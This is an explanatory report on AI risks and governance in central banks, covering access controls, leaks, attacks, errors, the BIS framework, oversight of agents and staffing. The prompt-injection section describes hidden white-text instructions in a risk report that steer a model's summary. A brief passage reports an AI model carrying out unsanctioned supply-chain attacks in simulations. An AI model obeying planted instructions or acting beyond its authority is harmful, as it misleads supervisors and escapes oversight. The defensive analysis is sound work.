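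A secure internal system can still show a document to the wrong colleague. Many organisations have old folders that are open to all staff by mistake, which did little harm while nobody knew where to look. An AI search tool finds them in seconds, so an economist who asks about mortgage lending might receive a paragraph from an examiner's notes on one lender.

The system should check the user's access rights before it searches, so that the model never receives a passage the user isn't allowed to read. Giving the model everything and instructing it to keep some of it secret is much weaker protection, because a user may find a wording that gets round the instruction. Saved conversations need the same protection as the files, because a governor's questions to a chatbot in the week before a policy meeting could reveal a good deal about the decision.

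Leaks of this kind are rarely obvious. A bank can look for unusually large uploads to outside sites, or for searches unrelated to a person's job. It can also test its access controls without risking real secrets by planting a fake confidential file with a distinctive phrase in it, then asking about the subject from an ordinary employee's account. If the phrase appears in the answer, the controls have failed.

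A trader who learned of an interest rate decision early could make a lot of money. Suppose investors think a quarter-point rise is as likely as no change, and announcing a rise would push up the yield on two-year government bonds by 0.125 percentage points. Such a bond loses about 1.9% of its value for each percentage point its yield rises, so its price would fall by 0.24%. A trader who knew the decision and had bet against €1 billion of these bonds would gain about €2.4 million. The decision might still be right, but the central bank would have to investigate its staff and might have to announce the decision early. A leaked inflation figure would cause similar trouble for a statistics department.

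### Instructions hidden in a document

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions for an AI system into text that the system will read. A bank might submit a 300-page risk report to its supervisor with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the bank's cash position as sound. The examiner would not see the line, but the model would read it with the rest of the report.

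The attack works because a language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's question and the document as one sequence of text. Older software had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a form field meant for data such as a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. That remedy isn't available for language models, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Developers can try to detect suspicious text, mark which part of the input is data, or train the model to give priority to its real instructions, but these methods all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

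The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. On this view, the bank should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. The NCSC expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* says that if the bank can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

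Even if a filter catches 99% of hidden instructions, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The attempts are easy to make, because anyone can email a central bank or reply to a public consultation.

The possible damage depends on what the system can do. A hidden instruction can leak a confidential file only if the system can both open the file and send information out. A tool that reads emails from the public should therefore have no access to examiners' files, and a tool that does have access should not be able to send messages or load outside web pages by itself. An agent should get a person's approval before it makes a payment, changes a record or shares a document. The person needs to see the actual payment, record or document, because a hidden instruction could also make the agent describe it falsely.

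Manipulated summaries are harder to contain, because a model needs no special permissions to write a summary. The damage depends on how the bank uses the text. Suppose economists score 500 company reports for tone, from −1 for gloomy to +1 for cheerful, and hidden instructions change the scores of ten reports from −1 to +1. The average rises by 10 × 2 ÷ 500 = 0.04, which is unlikely to affect a decision on interest rates. A supervisor who relies on a summary of one bank's report has no such protection, because all the evidence comes from the manipulated text. Removing invisible text before the model reads a document would block instructions hidden in white type, but an attacker can also put them in visible text deep in a long report.

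### Impersonation of officials

A deepfake can deceive the public or the central bank's own staff. A fake video of a governor announcing an emergency cut in interest rates could move the currency within minutes. People who traded on the false news would lose money, and some might doubt the next genuine announcement. A fake call from a deputy governor could persuade an employee to send a confidential file or approve a transfer from the country's reserves.

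Governors are easy to imitate because hours of their speeches and press conferences are online. Procedures are a better defence than listening for an unnatural voice, since the imitations keep improving. An employee who receives an unusual request by phone can hang up and call the official back on a number from the internal directory, and a large transfer can require two people to approve it separately. To protect the public, the central bank can announce decisions only on its own website and at fixed times, so that a video posted elsewhere is suspect. It also needs someone on duty who can issue a denial quickly, including at weekends.

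### AI-assisted intrusion

An attacker breaking into a network usually finds a flaw in some software, writes a program that exploits it, and moves from one computer to the next until they reach something valuable. AI can speed up each of these steps. In a BIS Bulletin of July 2026, BIS economists describe banks and payment systems as among the most heavily targeted and most interconnected parts of the economy. Financial institutions depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software and outside suppliers, so if attackers became much more capable, the damage could spread far beyond the first institution they break into.

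The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, reached a similar view in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It said the available evidence consistently indicated that the most advanced models can find large numbers of flaws, many of them serious, and that attackers can build AI agents into attacks that run without human intervention. It acknowledged that there were few data on how people use such models in practice.

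The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish the attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Success in the simulation shows technical ability, but a real attack on a central bank would also have to get past its security staff.

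Attackers' speed matters because defenders need time to repair their software. When a software company publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a central bank takes 14 days to test and install the repair on its payment system. If attackers need 30 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, the bank finishes 16 days before they do. If AI reduces their work to two days, the bank is exposed for 12 days. It can't skip the testing, because a faulty repair could stop payments just as an attack could. The number of flaws is a separate problem. A bank that learns of 60 serious flaws a month and can repair 40 falls behind by another 20 each month and has to choose which ones to leave open.

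An IMF note of June 2026 argues that the main concern for financial stability is that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws faster and in more places, and that the harm can spread through service providers and infrastructure that many institutions share. It considers new types of attack a lesser concern. The note also warns of attacks and defences at "machine speed", too fast for people to respond.

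If a central bank's payment system stopped at noon, a commercial bank waiting for €300 million from a second bank might be unable to pay €250 million to a third. The third bank would then be short of money even though nobody had attacked it. Policymakers might have to lend to banks in a hurry without up-to-date figures on which ones need the money. An intruder who changed a few records in a statistics department would do less immediate damage, but the central bank might publish and act on the false figures for months. Comparing the database with a protected copy of each incoming report before publication would reveal such changes.

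A central bank's own AI agents can also take harmful actions that nobody authorised, even if no outsider has tricked them. AISI found in September 2026 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The precautions are much the same as for prompt injection, because limiting an agent's access limits the damage whatever the cause.

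### What AI does for the defence

The AI ability that helps an attacker find a flaw in a system also helps the system's owner find it first. The owner has some advantages, such as access to the full source code, the freedom to test the system openly, and the power to repair it. AI can also read far more network records than a security team can, and group thousands of warnings into a few likely incidents. This could allow a small central bank with one or two security specialists to review warnings it would otherwise ignore.

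In 2024, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS surveyed central banks' cyber security experts, who already expected AI to improve threat detection and shorten response times. AI models have changed so much since then that the survey is now mainly of historical interest. Few projects followed at first. Later that year, cyber security made up only about 1% of the AI uses that central banks described to Araujo and colleagues, who suggest that shortages of equipment and staff held the projects back.

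Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will probably depend on how fast defenders can repair flaws. Old software contains many undiscovered flaws, but their number is limited. If central banks and their suppliers repair them faster than new software adds more, attackers should eventually have less to find. The period before that is dangerous because AI will have made the flaws easy to find while repairs are still waiting to be tested. A central bank can hurry its own programmers, but it depends on suppliers to repair the programs it buys.

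Araujo and colleagues warn that AI coding assistants can also create new security problems, especially when nobody reviews their work. A central bank that uses AI to write more code will therefore need to do more code review.

Security teams learn about attacks sooner if they share information about them. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, encouraged governments to promote cooperation between authorities, companies and universities. But an institution under attack has reasons to keep quiet, including the fear of alarming depositors or showing other attackers where it is weak.

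### Invented facts and missed errors

An AI system can give a wrong answer even when nobody has attacked it. Invented facts are the best-known example, and the usual remedy is to link to sources. A link shows that a document exists, but the document may not support the sentence that cites it, so someone has to read the relevant passage.

Checking only a sample is risky when errors are rare. Suppose an AI-written briefing contains 200 factual statements, four of them false, and a reviewer checks 20 at random. The reviewer has about a 65% chance of missing all four. A reviewer with limited time would do better to check every number that could affect the decision and leave the background paragraphs for last.

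Large errors are often less dangerous than small ones because people are more likely to notice them. In the earlier example of the badly labelled database, an adviser received an inflation figure of 1.0% when the correct one was 3.0%. Under a rule of thumb proposed by the economist John Taylor, the interest rate moves by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, so the wrong figure would imply a rate three points too low. Committee members follow inflation closely and would notice. An error of 0.2 points would look normal, yet it would change the recommended rate by 0.3 points, more than the quarter-point step in which central banks usually move. Committees don't follow the rule mechanically, but they do respond to the inflation figures they receive.

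A published statistic can have a correct total but errors in its parts. If a model assigns a builder's €2 billion loan to manufacturing, total lending is still right, so checking that the parts add up won't reveal the mistake. Lending to builders appears to fall, and a supervisor worried about the property market may relax for no reason. Comparing each industry's lending with the previous month's would be more likely to catch the mistake.

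These checks work only if the people doing them stay alert, which is hard when the system is right 98% of the time. A bank can measure their attention by planting known errors. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 75%. If they also find 60 real errors in the same period, the total is probably around 80, so they missed about 20. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Staff also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. Some central banks in the 2024 survey had procedures to prevent heavy reliance on AI from eroding those skills.

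### Answers that change

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Developers usually program it to select each word at random, in proportion to its probability, because this makes the writing more natural. They can switch the randomness off, but small differences in how the computers round their calculations can still change a word, which can then change the words that follow.

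Random variation in a model's answers hardly matters when drafting a letter, but it can create a false trend in a statistic. In the earlier example of a model that scores speeches for hints of higher interest rates, suppose that repeated scores of the same speech have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 speeches a quarter, the random error in the quarterly average is 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1. The change from one quarter to the next contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14. A reported rise of 0.1 in the index may therefore be due entirely to the model's randomness.

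Scoring each speech nine times and averaging the results would reduce that 0.14 to about 0.05. The bank should also save the instructions, the model version and every score, so that others can trace the published number. Chapman and colleagues list reproducibility among the requirements of a successful AI strategy. Reproducibility doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

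### Bias and results no one can explain

Bias is error that tends in one direction. Averaging reduces random errors but not bias, so a larger sample can make a biased result look more trustworthy than it is.

Bias in a model often comes from the records used to train it. Suppose two regions each have 100 small lenders, and 10% of the lenders in each have serious problems. Examiners inspected 50 lenders in the first region and found five with serious problems. They inspected ten in the second and found one. A model that treats every uninspected lender as sound will rate lenders in the first region as five times as risky. If the supervisor then sends more examiners there, they will find more problems, and the new records will appear to confirm the model. Counting problems per inspection would correct the figures in this example. In practice, examiners don't choose lenders at random, so the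 central bank also needs to make some random inspections.

A model trained mostly on English may also misjudge the tone of a report in Finnish, which would distort a comparison of business confidence between countries. Staff can test for this by having speakers of each language score the same sample of texts and checking whether the model's scores are consistently higher or lower than theirs.

Explainability matters most when a central bank has to justify what it did. Methods such as the Shapley value can show which inputs moved a forecast, but they are much harder to apply to a long answer from a language model. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because the explanation it generates may not describe how it produced the answer. If an inflation forecast jumps by half a percentage point and nobody can find the cause, the committee can't tell a real warning from a fault in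 the data. It could reasonably give the forecast less weight until staff have traced the change, although this may mean giving too little weight to a good forecast.

An unexplained result in supervision, like a money-laundering alert, should only start an inquiry. A bank that faces a fine or a higher capital requirement is usually entitled to reasons and may challenge them in court, where a model's high risk score would be a weak defence of the supervisor's decision. If the score leads an examiner to loans that the bank recorded at twice their value, the supervisor can base its case on the loan files instead.

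## Governance and staff

Access limits, tests and human review only work if someone at the central bank is responsible for them and knows how to carry them out. Cova's abstract contains no figures on strategies, policies, budgets, training or hiring, so the late 2024 survey remains the most detailed evidence on how central banks organise their work on AI.

### Strategies, policies and budgets

In that survey, 45% of central banks gave AI high importance in their strategic planning, 42% normal importance and 13% low. Araujo and colleagues found that only 35% had a policy on the use of AI, while 33% were writing one and 32% had none. Three banks, or 5%, had published their policy.

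Of the banks, 88% used generative AI and 75% restricted AI tools, but 35% had a finished policy. At least 53% were therefore using generative AI without a finished policy, and at least 40% had restrictions without one. A bank can impose a restriction quickly with a web filter and its existing secrecy rules. A policy takes longer because several departments have to agree on what staff may do, and until they agree, employees know which tools the bank has blocked but not which uses it would welcome.

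The gap was wider in emerging economies. Around half of their central banks had no AI guidelines, while most of those in advanced economies had at least begun to write some. Yet around half of the central banks in emerging economies expected to spend at least 5% of their budget on AI within three years, compared with less than a quarter in advanced economies. The overall share of almost half fits these figures only if most of the banks that answered the question were in emerging economies.

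A central bank can spend a larger share of its budget on AI than another bank and still spend less money. One that spends 5% of a $50 million budget has $2.5 million for AI, while one that spends 2% of $1 billion has $20 million. Writing a policy costs about the same whatever the size of the bank, so a shortage of money is a weak reason for not having one.

### Who runs the projects

Individual departments developed 68% of the AI projects in the 2024 survey, dedicated units ran 20%, and chief data officers coordinated the other 12%. A central function, often outside the IT department, was responsible for governing AI at 39% of the banks. More than half had not yet assigned that responsibility to anyone.

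When departments work alone, the people who need a tool decide how it should work. Examiners know which paragraphs of a risk report matter, and they can start a small trial without waiting for anyone. But the research department may be buying a similar tool at the same time. If six departments each test the same model for 30 working days, the bank uses 180 working days on tests. A shared 30-day test, followed by five days for each department to try the model on its own documents, would take 60 working days in total.

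A central unit avoids this duplication and applies the same rules to everyone, but it can become a bottleneck. If ten departments each want one system and the unit can build four a year, the last department waits two and a half years. By then its staff may have found a tool of their own. The unit may also build a system that examiners don't use because it doesn't fit how they work.

In a mixed arrangement, which Araujo and colleagues call federated or "hub-and-spoke", a central team sets the rules and provides shared models and security, while departments choose and build their own applications.

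| | Departments alone | One central unit | Central rules, departmental projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to start, but each department repeats the checks | Slow when requests pile up | Quick with tools that the central team has already cleared |
| Fit with users' needs | Usually the best | Weaker unless users join the project team | Good |
| Control of risk | Uneven, and nobody may know about every system | Consistent | Consistent if departments report what they build |

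The mixed arrangement suits most central banks, partly because few projects stay inside one department. Almost half of the projects in the 2024 survey involved at least three. A department can run a pilot by itself, but it needs the IT, security and budget teams to make the system part of regular work. In *Implementation and governance of artificial intelligence in central banks*, a summary of the survey, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues give this need for coordination as one reason so few systems had reached production. A small central bank may not be able to staff a central team, but a monthly committee could do much of the same work.

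In emerging economies, 28% of central banks had a central coordination function, compared with 52% in advanced economies. Bank Indonesia appears to be moving towards central coordination. Alvin Andhika Zulen presented a paper on the bank's "strategic journey toward enterprise AI adoption" at the BIS conference in Basel in August 2026. Enterprise adoption normally means adoption across the whole institution. Asia Times describes the bank's approach as gradual and focused on data quality, governance, staff, innovation, and keeping control of its data and strategic infrastructure.

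Such a programme would have to coordinate varied work. In three other papers presented at the conference, Bank Indonesia's staff used machine learning to find unusual behaviour in the country's financial accounts, payment data to estimate household consumption, and satellite measurements of light at night to estimate manufacturing output. A single unit would struggle to know all these subjects well, but the three teams could share computers, security rules and advice. Moving gradually gives the bank time to prepare its data and train people, but departments may lose patience and go ahead on their own.

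### The BIS framework of January 2025

The most detailed guidance on governing AI in central banks comes from the BIS group of risk managers from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. They found no entirely new method of managing AI risks and recommended adapting the methods central banks already use. Top management should first decide how much risk the bank will accept from AI, and for what benefit. The group considers it safer to start with non-critical internal tasks.

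The group took seven principles from existing frameworks. AI systems should be secure, reliable and ethical, and should comply with data privacy rules. Decisions that staff make with the help of AI should be explainable and transparent. The group uses "responsible" more narrowly than usual, to mean that AI assists human decisions and people can oversee and override it. "Accountable" means that users know and follow the bank's rules.

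These principles can conflict. Publishing how a supervisory model works would make it more transparent, but it would also help a bank hide problems from the model. The group says only that central banks should balance the principles, so someone has to settle each conflict. One of the group's suggested controls, using only AI results that the central bank can explain, is too strict if taken literally, because it would rule out most of what a language model writes. A more workable rule would be to use only results that staff can check against the source.

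Three further principles concern the rules, which have to keep up with the technology. Control means setting limits, agility means giving teams the authority to decide, and autonomy means letting staff, not the AI, make some governance decisions by themselves.

The framework divides the work among the "three lines of defence" that banks and central banks already use for other risks. The first line, the department that uses the system, is responsible for the risks, assesses them and puts controls in place. The second line, usually the risk management and compliance staff, sets the method, writes the policies and challenges the first line's assessment. The third line, internal audit, independently checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

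The framework is unclear about who watches for data drift, which happens when new data differ so much from earlier data that a model becomes less accurate. It lists this task among the first line's duties and again in the monitoring that the second line should develop. Each line might assume the other is doing it, so a central bank should name one person to be responsible. The second line may also lack experience with AI, since many risk departments in Central Banking's survey did not use it. People who have never used a language model will find it harder to challenge a confident project team.

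The group recommends ten actions:

1. Set up a senior AI committee with members from different fields, or give the job to an existing committee.
2. Agree on principles for responsible use.
3. Write an AI framework and update existing guidance.
4. Keep an inventory of AI tools.
5. Map the processes that could benefit from AI and the people each tool affects.
6. Assess risks and controls in detail.
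7. Monitor the systems regularly.
8. Report anomalies and incidents to the committee.
9. Train staff.
10. Review the framework regularly and adapt it.

The report also says central banks should prohibit practices such as rushing to publish AI-generated documents without proper review, using generative AI in a critical process before it is well calibrated, training it on sensitive information, and letting an AI tool modify its own algorithms.

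### One system from proposal to retirement

Suppose a central bank's supervision department wants an AI assistant that summarises examiners' files. The framework leaves the details to each bank, so the thresholds and some of the decision-makers in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | What would stop the project or suspend the system |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Head of supervision | Nobody will own the system, or the bank already has one like it |
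| Risk rating | Supervision proposes, risk management challenges | The risk exceeds the limit set by top management even with controls |
| Data check | The files' owner and information security | The planned computers are not cleared for confidential files |
| Test | Examiners who did not build the assistant | It misses serious problems too often |
| Approval | AI committee | Legal, security or risk staff have an unresolved objection |
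| Human review | The examiner responsible for each file | Examiners keep finding statements that the file does not support |
| Monitoring | Supervision, with reports to risk management | Accuracy falls below the limit, or the model changes without a new test |
| Incident report | Head of supervision suspends, the committee allows a restart | Nobody can find or correct the cause |
| Retirement | AI committee | A decision under appeal still depends on the system's records |

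The inventory entry records the assistant's owner, purpose, users, model version and data. It also lets the committee see whether another department has already tested the same model.

The BIS group would base the project's risk rating on the sensitivity of the model's training data, inputs and outputs. Examiners' files would put the project near the top of the scale. Many institutions also score the likelihood and impact of each possible failure. *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banking*, a guide for commercial banks from Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, includes a risk matrix with five classes. If the supervision department gives a missed warning a likelihood of 3 out of 5 and an impact of 5, the score is 15 out of 25. Human review might lower the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10.

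Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). The bank could address this weakness by requiring the committee to approve any project with a possible impact of 5, whatever its overall score.

For the test, examiners could choose 60 old files that each contained a serious problem and check whether the assistant's summaries mention it. Finding all 60 would be encouraging, but an assistant that misses 5% of such problems would still do so about once in 20 attempts. After n tests without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below 1%, the bank would need about 300 such files without a miss, and a small central bank may not have that many.

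Because examiners miss problems too, the bank should compare examiners who use the assistant with examiners who don't, rather than expect perfection. If those with the assistant miss two of the 60 problems and those without it miss four, that is modest evidence for the assistant, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The committee also has to decide whether the benefit justifies the effort. Suppose the department handles 300 files a year, and an examiner needs ten hours to read one. With the assistant, reading the summary and checking the important passages takes four hours. The department saves 1,800 hours a year, roughly the working time of one examiner. If the committee insists that someone still read every file in full, the saving disappears. A reasonable compromise is to have a second examiner read a random tenth of the files in full, which takes 300 hours and reduces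 the saving to 1,500.

The BIS group's rule for human review is that staff should treat AI results as drafts and an expert in the subject should check them. In this example, the examiner signs the summary and is responsible for it, including anything the assistant left out, and so has a reason to look at the file.

The 30 files that examiners read in full each year also serve as monitoring. If the assistant began to leave out something important in 10% of files, there would be only a 4% chance that none of the 30 readings revealed it. At a rate of 3%, that chance would be 40%, so examiners could easily miss a small decline. The readings are also spread over a year, so the department should repeat the test on the 60 old files whenever the model changes.

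Suppose one of these readings shows that a summary left out loans to a director's relatives. The examiner reports it and the head of supervision suspends the assistant. The technical staff find that the system skips scanned pages. They correct the fault, but earlier summaries may have the same gap, so the department also has to find every file with scanned pages and check whether an examiner relied on its summary. This is practical only if the system has kept a log of what it produced, when and for whom. The committee then receives a report on the cause and decides whether the assistant can return.

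None of the ten actions covers retiring an AI system. The bank should withdraw the assistant's access to the files and delete its search index, which contains confidential text. It also has to keep the records it would need to explain past decisions. Before switching the system off, the head of supervision should check that the bank has enough examiners to read 300 files a year without it.

A central bank should not put every tool through all of this. The BIS group calls for more validation even for lower-risk uses of generative AI. But if a bank takes three months to approve a tool for translating published speeches, its staff will be more likely to use unapproved ones. The group warns of this "shadow AI" and suggests looking for it in network traffic. A short form and one person's approval would be enough for the translation tool.

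### Systems that act over many steps

The framework dates from January 2025, before AI agents were in wide use. Central banks are now building these agents. At the August conference, the Bank of Thailand presented an "agentic AI framework" to monitor risks at large companies whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

The framework already covers part of the problem. Its definition of AI includes systems with different levels of autonomy, and the BIS group recommends asking how autonomous a supplier's model is. The group also warns against unnecessary permissions, such as letting a tool delete documents when it only needs to read them.

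However, its rule that staff should treat AI results as drafts does not transfer easily to agents. An examiner can correct a summary before it has any effect, but once an agent has emailed a bank to ask about its losses, nobody can take the question back. Having staff approve every step soon becomes impractical. If agents carry out 40 tasks a day with 50 steps each, staff have to approve 2,000 steps, which takes almost 17 hours at 30 seconds per step. If only two steps in each task are hard to undo, staff can approve those in 40 minutes and let the agents do the rest.

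Rating projects by the sensitivity of their data also misses some of the danger. An agent that handles only published statistics would get a low rating, even if it could replace the inflation figure on the central bank's website. The rating should also depend on what the agent can change and how easily staff can undo the changes.

Agents are also harder to approve, because their purpose can change without new software. For example, the committee might approve an agent that collects missing documents from banks. Since the agent can read files and send emails, an employee could tell it to start asking banks about their answers too. The inventory should therefore list each agent's approved tasks and permissions, and a new task should require a new rating.

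Speed is also a problem, because an agent that corrects one record every ten seconds makes 360 corrections an hour, while the committee may meet once a month. Monitoring therefore has to include automatic limits, such as a pause after 20 corrections until someone has checked them. The bank also needs a record of every step for incident reports, because the cause of a wrong correction may lie in a file that the agent misread an hour earlier.

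The committee, the inventory and the three lines of defence remain useful for overseeing AI agents. The central bank mainly has to change the risk rating, the rule on human review and the monitoring. The tenth recommended action gives it a regular opportunity to do so.

### Finding and keeping specialists

All these steps need people who understand both AI and the work of a central bank. In the 2024 survey, the two main obstacles to adopting AI were a shortage of skills and the difficulty of dealing with its risks. The SEACEN Centre also lists the availability of skilled staff among the challenges for central banks in Asia and the Pacific.

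Central banks compete with many other employers for data scientists, engineers and cyber security specialists. Araujo and colleagues say that limited career prospects and a lack of appeal as employers also make hiring difficult. Public pay scales usually tie salary to rank, so an excellent engineer may have to become a manager to earn more, and the bank then loses much of the engineer's technical work. Araujo and colleagues suggest specialised career tracks, which allow promotion without managing people. Central banks can also offer interesting data and work of public importance, but these won't persuade everyone to accept a much lower salary.

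Even a good team is vulnerable to departures if it is small. Suppose each engineer has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. If only one engineer understands the assistant for supervisory files, the chance that this person will still be there after three years is 42%. If two understand it, the chance that at least one will remain is 67%. Good documentation also helps, and it costs less than hiring a third engineer.

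Most projects in the 2024 survey involved external consultants, especially projects with larger teams. Araujo and colleagues consider this sensible because AI work is often limited in time and requires particular skills. That is true of building a system, and most of the projects lasted less than a year, but a successful system may run for many years after the contractors leave. The bank's own staff then have to test new versions and investigate incidents, so they should work alongside the contractors from the start, and the contract should require a proper handover. The BIS group adds that a bank whose own staff know little about AI will depend more on its suppliers, who might mishandle its data.

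AI may ease the shortage of programmers. Central banks in the 2024 survey expected its largest effects in coding and data analysis, so a small team with good coding tools may now be able to build what once required a large team. This makes it more important to have staff who can describe exactly what a system should do and recognise when it does not do it. Experienced examiners and statisticians are often better at that than a newly hired engineer.

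### Training everyone else

Most employees need to know which AI tools they may use, which information they may enter and how to check an answer, but not how to build a model. The Bank of England offers basic AI literacy courses for staff in general and "AI fluency" programmes for its data experts, and the European Central Bank has an action plan for developing AI skills. The BIS group recommends separate basic and specialist training, and regular refreshers for the first line in technical and risk management skills.

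Good training would use the employees' own work. Examiners could receive a file and an AI summary of it that omits something serious, and have an hour to find the omission. Members of the AI committee need a different exercise, such as questioning a project team whose test results look better than they are. Auditors should practise tracing a decision back through the logs.

Training does not stop people from losing skills they no longer use. If ten examiners shared the 300 files in the earlier example, each would have read 30 a year in full before the assistant was introduced. With the assistant, each reads an average of three in full, as part of the random checks. An experienced examiner may manage with that for some time, but a new one will hardly learn from three files what a troubled bank looks like.

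Pairing a new examiner with an experienced one on each of the 30 files would be better than giving most of the full readings to the newest examiners. The full readings are how the department finds out what the assistant leaves out, and beginners are the least likely to notice. The two examiners would read each file separately and compare notes before they see the summary. This would take another 300 hours a year and reduce the saving from 1,500 hours to 1,200.
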